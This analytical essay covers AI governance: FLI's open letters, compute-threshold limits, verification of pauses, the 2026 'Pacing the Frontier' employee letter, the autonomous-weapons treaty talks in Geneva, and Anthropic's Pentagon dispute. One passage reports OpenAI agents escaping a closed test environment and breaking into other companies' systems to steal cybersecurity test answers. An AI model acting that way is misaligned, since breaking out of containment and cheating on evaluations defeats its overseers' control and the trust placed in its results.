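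The 2023 pause letter was more specific. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power so that they could notice a secret training run. The weak point was the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody had defined. In its FAQ, FLI suggested a limit on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

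The most recent of the four requests is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's website dates it 22 September 2025, but the institute released it on 22 October, according to its newsletter and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

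FLI's press release, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In it, Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but not the second, since a system that scientists considered perfectly safe would still be prohibited if the public did not want it. The signers didn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Because they want to prohibit development, an inspector would also have to decide which of today's projects are on the way to superintelligence.

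| Request | What it would prohibit | Who would have to act | How anyone would detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 weapons letter | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | States, by implication | Not specified |
| 2018 pledge | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | The signers; governments, through new laws | Not specified |
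| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | A "public and verifiable" pause; tracking of large computing resources |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence until both conditions are met | Not specified | Not specified |

### Why a weapons ban suited AI researchers

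The 2015 signers wrote that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", just as most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological ones. This was true, and most AI researchers also had nothing to lose if governments banned such weapons.

The signers feared that if other people used AI to build weapons, a public backlash might hold back the whole field and its benefits. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. A researcher could therefore sign out of conscience, concern for the field's reputation, or both.

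The argument depends on whether weapons can be separated from the rest of AI. Some of Russell's colleagues objected that they had no control over how other people used their inventions. In his 2022 essay, Russell answered that doing nothing amounted to a vote for continued development, and pointed out that doctors had taken a stand on their profession's part in executions. Doctors can refuse to attend an execution and still practise medicine, and AI researchers who refuse to work on weapons are almost as free to continue their other work.

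A chemist who won't make nerve gas has plenty of other chemistry to do. But a pause in 2023 would have stopped OpenAI and its rivals from training more powerful models, which was their central purpose. They would have lost time, money and perhaps their lead.

Most AI researchers still gave up little by signing. FLI stressed that it was not asking for a pause in AI development generally and that its request affected only "a very small pool of actors". A professor who could never have afforded to train a successor to GPT-4 gave up as little in 2023 as in 2015. However, the 2015 request would mostly have restricted governments and armies, while the 2023 request would have restricted some of the most successful researchers in the profession. The professors' willingness to sign was poor evidence that those researchers would agree.

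### What replaced the appeal to self-interest

FLI partly relied on the laboratories' own words. It quoted OpenAI as saying that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and added, "We agree. That point is now." It also argued that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". In 2015 the signers had spoken for their profession, but FLI was now saying that part of it had too much power.

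It also offered the laboratories a reward for stopping, a long "AI summer" in which people could enjoy using existing systems while society adapted to them. This appealed more to users than to companies that hoped to sell the next system.

FLI's best precedent was a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975. Biologists had stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because the work might be dangerous. There, scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules for others. FLI argued that this had built public trust and led to faster progress later. The comparison is closer than the one with chemical weapons, because the biologists were restricting their own research. But they faced far less commercial competition than AI researchers do. Genentech, which pioneered the commercial use of the technique,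 opened only in 1976.

The other precedents in the pause letter are human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. These are weaker precedents because most biologists never did such work. They resemble the weapons ban, in which a profession gives up something peripheral to its work.

Some signers of the pause letter had their own professional argument, based on engineering standards. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signers for their reasons in *Why They're Worried*. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told them that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering". This appeal suits the later campaign better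 than the argument about chemists, because engineers are expected to apply safety standards to their main work. Russell's description of the 2025 statement as a demand for safety measures belongs to the same tradition.

By 2025 FLI was also appealing to the public. It published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because people who want more regulation or have no opinion don't support the status quo but may not object to a race. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of opposition, and it is still a majority.

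The older appeal still draws support when it concerns weapons. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. They could ask their employers to refuse one kind of customer without asking them to stop building better models.

### A minimum weight for autonomous weapons

Campaigners who persuade others that a limit is needed must still define it. In late 2019, a group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met at Tegmark's house in Boston to try to define a limit on them. The group included AI researchers and experts on diplomacy, arms control and the military. When the discussion seemed to be getting nowhere, they considered banning only weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload.

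Weight is a reasonable proxy for this danger. Russell estimated that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. If a treaty set a hypothetical minimum weight of 5 kilograms, a container that can carry about 25 tonnes would hold at most 5,000 legal weapons, so an attacker would need at least 200 containers to transport a million. The major powers could still develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, which made the compromise easier for them to accept.

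The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russian diplomats feared an arms race after an engineer in Russia designed a bullet that would explode inside its victim. They called a meeting where states agreed to ban exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. According to Russell, the ban still holds, at least approximately.

Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing, but he expected the limit to "come under constant pressure" as manufacturers competed to make cheaper and more agile weapons. He also expected a black market in the small ones. If armies may legally use a 5-kilogram weapon that chooses whom to kill, a manufacturer can ask why a 4-kilogram one is any worse. Under a total ban, both would be illegal. Russell thought this simplicity partly explained why the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked. States may not use even irritant gases in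 war, although many allow their police to use them.

His own precedent somewhat weakens his argument, since an apparently arbitrary limit of 400 grams has lasted for more than 150 years. But that limit was probably under less pressure, because an exploding bullet gives an army little that an ordinary bullet does not, whereas small autonomous weapons could be extremely useful.

### A maximum for training compute

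Compute became the usual proxy for danger in AI. FLI wrote in 2023 that most researchers considered the amount of computation used to train a model a good indication of its power. Governments also adopted this measure, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two of their thresholds, both counted in floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The European Union's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American export framework, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶.

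Neither limit is a prohibition, but a pause could use the same kind of limit. Barnett (2025) mentions proposals for thresholds above which developers would have to report their training runs, accept monitoring or stop. He also points out that developers can improve a model without more compute by finding more efficient algorithms, which a compute limit would not restrict.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. If a government set a limit of 10²⁶ operations and left it unchanged for two years, a developer could then legally train a model that would have required 36 times the limit at the start. To hold capability constant, the government would have to divide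 the limit by six every year. The rate is an estimate of past progress and may change, but even a twofold annual improvement would steadily weaken a fixed limit.

Russell's worry about constant pressure therefore applies to compute too, but in a different way. The weapons compromise set a minimum size, so even when technology allows smaller weapons, arms manufacturers would have to break the treaty or persuade governments to change it. The compute limit is a maximum. As technology improves, AI developers can make dangerous models with less compute, so they can obey the rule and still build what it was meant to prevent.

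Regulators would also face pressure to raise the limit. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, as training runs grow. Companies with ordinary products may then complain that the rules cover too much, while people worried about safety complain that they cover too little, and both complaints could be right.

Training methods have changed too. Developers used to spend nearly all their compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also train models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that for one version of OpenAI's o1 model, this reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o. It warned that a future model might be far more capable than a threshold was meant to allow while using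 only a fraction of the permitted compute.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the models, so Anthropic's most capable ones may have used more.

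If so, a limit of 10²⁶ would still cover the strongest models for now, and a lower limit would cover more. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent tests for models above 10²⁵. But sixfold annual gains would cancel the effect of lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a more modest use of such limits, as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. This is sensible because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to run some unnecessary tests. A ban at the same threshold would block that model and allow a dangerous one just below it.

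Compute still matters for slowing AI down. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new algorithms. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research might stay effective longer than a limit on each training run, though it would also stop much more work that is harmless.

### How an outsider could check

The alternatives to compute measure capability more directly but are harder for outsiders to check. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on "common limits" based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

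Basing the limit on loss avoids one of the problems with basing it on compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same compute, the model predicts text better and its loss falls, so the developer reaches the limit sooner. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of using loss. One is that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could stop at the agreed loss and continue to make the model more capable there.

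Inspectors may be able to find a large data centre without the owner's help, but they can't measure a model's loss unless the developer gives them access. A company trying to evade the limit would have a reason to report a worse result than the true one. Anyone designing a pause must therefore choose between a rough measure that outsiders can partly observe and a better one that requires the company's cooperation.

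Some companies have begun giving outsiders access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company also planned to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

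One of the first results was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, and it exposes a conflict in any pause between competitors, because the details that would prove how fast a company is advancing may also teach its rivals to advance as quickly. Readers of the assessment have to trust METR, much as states that join a treaty have to trust its inspectors with secrets.

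### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, studied what the signatures meant. They emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". A large majority also did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The logician Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

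They signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful, and others hoped to alert regulators or inform the public. Their own worries included disinformation, unemployment, fraud and the power of a few companies. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried that countries would adapt the new models for war and start an arms race, which was the fear behind the 2015 weapons letter. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry but did not want it to hold back research, although a halt to training would have held back research on the largest models.

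Struckman and Kupiec called their sample exceptionally small and biased. Only 37 of the 143 people they contacted (26 percent) contributed anything, so even if all 37 had rejected the apocalyptic scenario, the views of the other 106 would remain unknown. They deliberately wrote to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. Everyone they approached had signed early, many after a personal invitation from FLI, and may have differed from the thousands who signed later. The study was coursework and had not been peer reviewed.

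The results are too weak to estimate how many signers feared extinction, but they do show that a signature was not proof of that fear. Most signers had no part in writing the letter and first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI acknowledged at the time that not all of them agreed with it completely. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he had weighed up the text and found that on average it matched what he believed.

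The letters alone may not show how researchers' opinions changed. A person who signed against weapons in 2015 and for a pause in 2023 may have come to fear losing control of AI, or may only have wanted regulators to deal with fraud. Signatures on a short text with one demand are easier to interpret. The extinction statement is a single sentence, so someone who signed it could hardly have disagreed with most of it.

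### What became of the pause

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the laboratories did not pause their research in 2023. The idea of a pause returned in the summer of 2026, this time with support from inside the companies.

One laboratory, OpenAI, did stop training for a time, but because of an accident rather than a letter. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident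 had forced the company to pause its own model training.

A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such research. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

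The employees asked for much less than FLI had in 2023. They wanted governments to be able to arrange a pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". So they began with verification, which the 2015 signers had left out and FLI had covered in a few words. The signers of the 2018 pledge had similarly complained that the world lacked the technical tools and institutions to manage an arms race in autonomous weapons. Anca Dragan, now head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, signed both.

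The employees' letter also solved the problem of professional interest in a new way, because researchers could sign it and keep working on more powerful models. This probably helped to attract signatures, but it makes them weaker evidence of what the signers would give up. The signers made up about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a rough count reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

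Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the pause letter, accused the employees of playing down the danger. He noted that "address emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests or to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people support the request without agreeing about the risk. Struckman and Kupiec had found the same mixture of motives among signers of a much blunter text.

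In September Amodei went further and urged companies to slow down. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers could not agree on a response. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an edition of his technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

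Amodei opposes a general pause, and his delay is shorter than the six months that FLI wanted. But it would recur with each big advance, whereas FLI's pause could have ended with nothing to stop the next training run. Amodei's delay also depends on what a company does with a model and not only on how much compute went into it, so better algorithms would not automatically make it ineffective. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and check that nobody was using the model early.

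Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders wants something closer to FLI's original demands. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Several AI bills were still in committee in December 2026, and a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, will meet in January.

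## Whether a weapons treaty would be practice for governing advanced AI

In November 2020 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that governments should practise by governing autonomous weapons before they have to govern advanced AI. He called the governance of these weapons "a dry-run, and precedent". He thought that if rival states could agree to limit the weapons, they would have institutions and habits ready for the harder problem. No other argument connected the two causes so directly. Six years later there is still no weapons treaty.

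### Why Aguirre considered weapons good practice

Aguirre began with what autonomous weapons and advanced AI have in common. Both involve a race in which people neglect safety for fear of coming second. Governments and armies are bound to be involved with the weapons and may well be involved with advanced AI. Both encourage secrecy, and people may be unable to predict what either kind of system will do. He also thought that the danger in both comes from the systems' incompetence at first and from their competence later.

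Some of the engineering problems are similar too. An autonomous weapon that can refuse a commander's illegal order is an armed machine that can disobey people, but with one that can't refuse, the army loses the protection of a soldier who might say no. Designers of advanced AI must also choose between a system that always obeys and one that sometimes overrules its users.

Aguirre did not expect existing bodies to provide this practice. International organisations such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave military questions out of their work on AI to make agreement easier. Their diplomats therefore avoid the disputes about national power that would matter most in a race to build advanced AI.

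He then argued that weapons were the easiest place to start. When FLI polled leading AI researchers on a list of principles, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. In one public survey, 61 percent opposed the weapons and 22 percent favoured them. In another, 73 percent of Europeans wanted a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both surveys, and Aguirre admitted that most people probably knew little about the subject. Few companies were making money from the weapons yet, so there was no strong lobby to defend them.

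One reader doubted that researchers were firmly opposed to autonomous weapons, citing a survey in which many were willing to work for the US Defense Department. Another replied that the survey had a very low response rate and had not asked directly about such weapons. A researcher might accept military money to improve disaster relief and still refuse to work on a weapon.

The two halves of Aguirre's argument are in tension, because the easier autonomous weapons were to limit, the less a treaty would have shown about governments' ability to govern advanced AI. The weapons looked easy to limit because they were unpopular and earned little money, while advanced AI has over a billion users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies.

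Aguirre had written that a treaty would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves everyone's interests. Another reader objected that countries in a prisoner's dilemma may know this and still race. Aguirre agreed and said he had written unclearly. If the reader is right, the useful practice would come from inspections and penalties, and a treaty without them would do little to prepare governments for governing advanced AI.

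### Why effective altruists needed persuading

Aguirre was writing for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them prioritize preventing human extinction. He had the "strong impression" that parts of the movement considered autonomous weapons a minor issue, or somebody else's problem. The dry-run argument gave those who cared mainly about advanced AI a reason to care about the weapons too.

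He also appealed to their habit of estimating expected deaths. He cited estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades, and he thought such a war would kill one to seven billion people. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 percent, expected deaths would rise by 500,000 at the lowest estimates and about 140 million at the highest.

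Kyle Bogosian, who had already disputed Aguirre's claims about drone swarms, compared this with the number of soldiers the weapons might save. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in three decades. Middling estimates put the chance of nuclear war at 10 percent and the deaths at four billion. Raising that chance to 11 percent would add 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the number of lives saved. Raising it by one six-hundredth of its original value would be enough to cancel the saving.

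Bogosian thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, because a government can accept compensation for a destroyed robot more easily than for a dead soldier. But he came to agree that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the weapons' direct effects. The calculation shows why a small change in that risk would matter, but neither man had data on whether autonomous weapons would cause one.

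Bogosian was sceptical before the exchange. In an essay prompted by the company founders' letter of August 2017, he had urged effective altruists not to campaign against the weapons. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army. He wrote that soldiers follow memorised rules about when to shoot and rarely deliberate about each killing. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, others check the coordinates, and a gun crew fires, so no single person weighs the whole decision. He thought an autonomous weapon would be no more impersonal than that.

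### Bogosian's objections to the dry run

Bogosian agreed that armies would be a good place to learn about AI safety, but drew the opposite conclusion from Aguirre. In 2017 he had argued that safety requirements would be strictest for machines built to kill people, and that researchers could apply what the military learned to other kinds of AI. He thought a total ban would waste this opportunity. In 2020 he wrote, "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI" (human-level AI), and said he wanted to prepare for its safe development instead.

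Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive systems and on weapons that do not kill. He added that societies could practise deciding what to delegate to machines in other fields, such as the courts. This answers the worry about lost experience fairly well. The other half of the objection is now weaker for Aguirre's own institute, FLI, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and so needs practice at negotiating bans. That practice is less useful to anyone who shares Bogosian's goal of safe development.

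Bogosian also asked what anyone had learned from the Ottawa Treaty against landmines that would help countries coordinate on advanced AI. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it explodes without anyone deciding whom to kill. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that governments had learned something from it about controlling dangerous technology.

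They had, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. Negotiators later tried to add a system of checks and gave up in 2001, after the United States rejected their draft. Both treaties made a weapon disreputable, which is valuable when a few violations do limited harm, but disgrace after the event would help little if a single violation could produce an AI system that nobody can control.

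Bogosian's last main objection was about timing. In 2017 he wrote that arms control seems to work only while a weapon is not vital to national security. In 2020 he accepted that agreement on AI weapons looked fairly easy to reach, but he expected this to change as the weapons became more useful in battle. He thought defence companies would then lobby for them and governments would say that national security required them. He suggested that countries might agree more easily about civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connections.

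Aguirre replied that if such agreements were easy, that was because they mattered less. Almost nobody cares about a treaty on internet connections, and he wanted to show that countries could agree on something armies do care about. This is a reasonable reply, but the war in Ukraine has since made agreement harder by making drones, and autonomy in them, far more valuable to armies. The landmine treaty has weakened for a similar reason. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave it because they wanted landmines for their defence.

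The two also disagreed about how to reach an agreement. Bogosian worried that campaigners were mostly addressing the United States and other liberal democracies. If they made the weapons shameful only there, those countries might disarm while others did not. Aguirre thought a country must be willing in principle to give up a weapon before it can negotiate about it. Bogosian pointed out that the country must also be willing to build the weapon, because otherwise it has no credible threat to persuade its rivals with. The United States did not clearly meet either condition. Aguirre noted that US policy in 2020 largely ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, while US diplomats opposed a treaty that would have applied the same restraint to every country.

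### Whether one cause harms the other

Some people told Aguirre that the weapons campaign might antagonise the US military and government, and that AI researchers might then lose influence over other matters. Someone who thinks advanced AI is the greater danger might therefore prefer to stay silent about weapons. Aguirre called this "terribly misguided". He believed that limits on the weapons would make the United States safer, and that officials failed to see this partly because AI experts did not tell them. He also pointed out that people in government have different interests and would not all take offence.

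Other researchers make the opposite complaint, that talk of superintelligence has drawn attention away from weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued this in a 2024 paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They thought the danger from weapons was nearer and that predicting it required fewer assumptions about how the technology would develop. For example, robots could make wars easier to start even without superhuman AI.

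The paper is right about the assumptions, since a drone can make a war cheaper without being smarter than people. It also seems plausible that autonomous weapons have received less attention since 2023. But one cause took attention from the other only if journalists and politicians would otherwise have talked about weapons, and they might instead have ignored AI altogether. ChatGPT made many people interested in AI for the first time, which could benefit campaigners on both issues.

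The Future of Life Institute (FLI), at least, is still campaigning against autonomous weapons. It co-sponsored the New York forum in September 2026 with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), its head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, called starting negotiations "the clear next step".

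Humanitarian organisations were therefore willing to work with an institute best known for its warnings about advanced AI. The Elders share some of those warnings, and in February 2024 they joined FLI in an open letter that listed uncontrolled AI among the threats to humanity's existence. The Red Cross has also shared a platform with FLI, but that does not mean it agrees with FLI about extinction. It has kept to the narrower subject of weapons, and after the Geneva conference in November, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules on them.

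Some humanitarian campaigners do use similar language. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy and humanitarian groups had framed the debate over autonomous weapons as existential. They meant that governments must act before the weapons become too common to regulate. Someone can accept this warning without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

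### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

The review conference of November 2026 was the best chance in years to begin treaty negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as his deadline for an agreement. In September an expert group had adopted a report by consensus, and more than 70 states had said they were ready to start negotiating. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, described the report as a minimum, "not the ceiling". Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told the New York forum that states had already agreed on elements for a future instrument.

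Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That week, Stop Killer Robots published a count of supporters under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST described the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

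The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the changes in wording are specific:

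| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
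| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty had already given up a guarantee that the result would be binding, but Russia still objected to a commitment to negotiate.

The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only afterwards will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any state can block the binding version. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The step is small, because the group now has to produce a text but states have not settled the main dispute, which is whether it will be binding.

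Tegmark was harsher, calling the result "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He blamed the consensus rule and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard".

### What the General Assembly could do

The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and states met for informal consultations in New York the following May. The resolution was not binding, but a similar majority could vote to open treaty negotiations.

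The UN General Assembly has used votes to advance weapons treaties before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. In 2017 most of the world's states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, after the Assembly had voted to begin the talks. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

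Campaigners must therefore choose between a forum where the United States and Russia take part and can block a treaty, and one where a treaty can pass without them. A treaty without them might still help by making the weapons less respectable, restricting manufacturers in the countries that join, and reducing sales to armed groups. It would do much less to stop the arms race that researchers feared in 2015.

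For advanced AI the second route would be weaker still, because a ban that bound a hundred countries but not the United States or China would leave out nearly all the leading laboratories. Resolutions and stigma could put pressure on those two governments, but an effective ban would still need their consent.

### What failure at the easy case implies

If the weapons really were the easiest case, the lack of a treaty is bad news for anyone hoping to govern advanced AI. An invented example shows why. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave even odds that the major powers would accept binding limits on a military technology they valued. Suppose too that a weapons treaty had a 60 percent chance of existing by the end of 2026 if the powers were willing, and a 10 percent chance if they were not.

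Having seen no treaty, this person should lower the chance that the powers are willing from 50 percent to about 31 percent. If the weapons had been a much easier case, where willing powers would succeed 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to 10 percent. So the more someone believed Aguirre's claim that this was the easiest win available, the more pessimistic they should now be about the powers' willingness.

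A treaty on autonomous weapons was probably never a very easy case. Public opposition to the weapons and support from 98 governments mattered little under a rule that gave each opposing government a veto. One of these governments was also fighting a war in which drones caused most of the casualties. Bogosian's prediction that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful fits this record better than Aguirre's hope for an early success.

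Governments may behave differently with advanced AI, because fear of losing control of it could give them a reason to hold back that they lack with weapons. The weapons talks provide little evidence about how governments behave when they fear their own technology.

The two most important governments, the United States and China, may also prefer to deal with each other directly. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in the same month that American diplomats resisted a treaty mandate in Geneva. These are only declarations, but they concern human control of AI and did not require persuading 126 other countries.

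The Geneva talks have given diplomats some practice, though not the kind Aguirre hoped for. They now know how easily one or two states can use a consensus rule to delay a result, and people designing an AI treaty can avoid that rule. But the delegates spent the last night arguing about whether they were allowed to negotiate, and they gained little experience with inspections or penalties, which an agreement on advanced AI would need most.

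### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A 2026 contract dispute involved both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its general-purpose model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company was otherwise willing to let the military use Claude in war, but the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for every lawful purpose. The dispute ended a $200 million contract.

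This demand mattered more because no international agreement specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so "every lawful purpose" could include them. If the United States had joined a ban, the phrase would have excluded them, and Anthropic would not have needed its own restriction.

Besides ending the contract, the government then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with it, and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with the company. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She permanently blocked these measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

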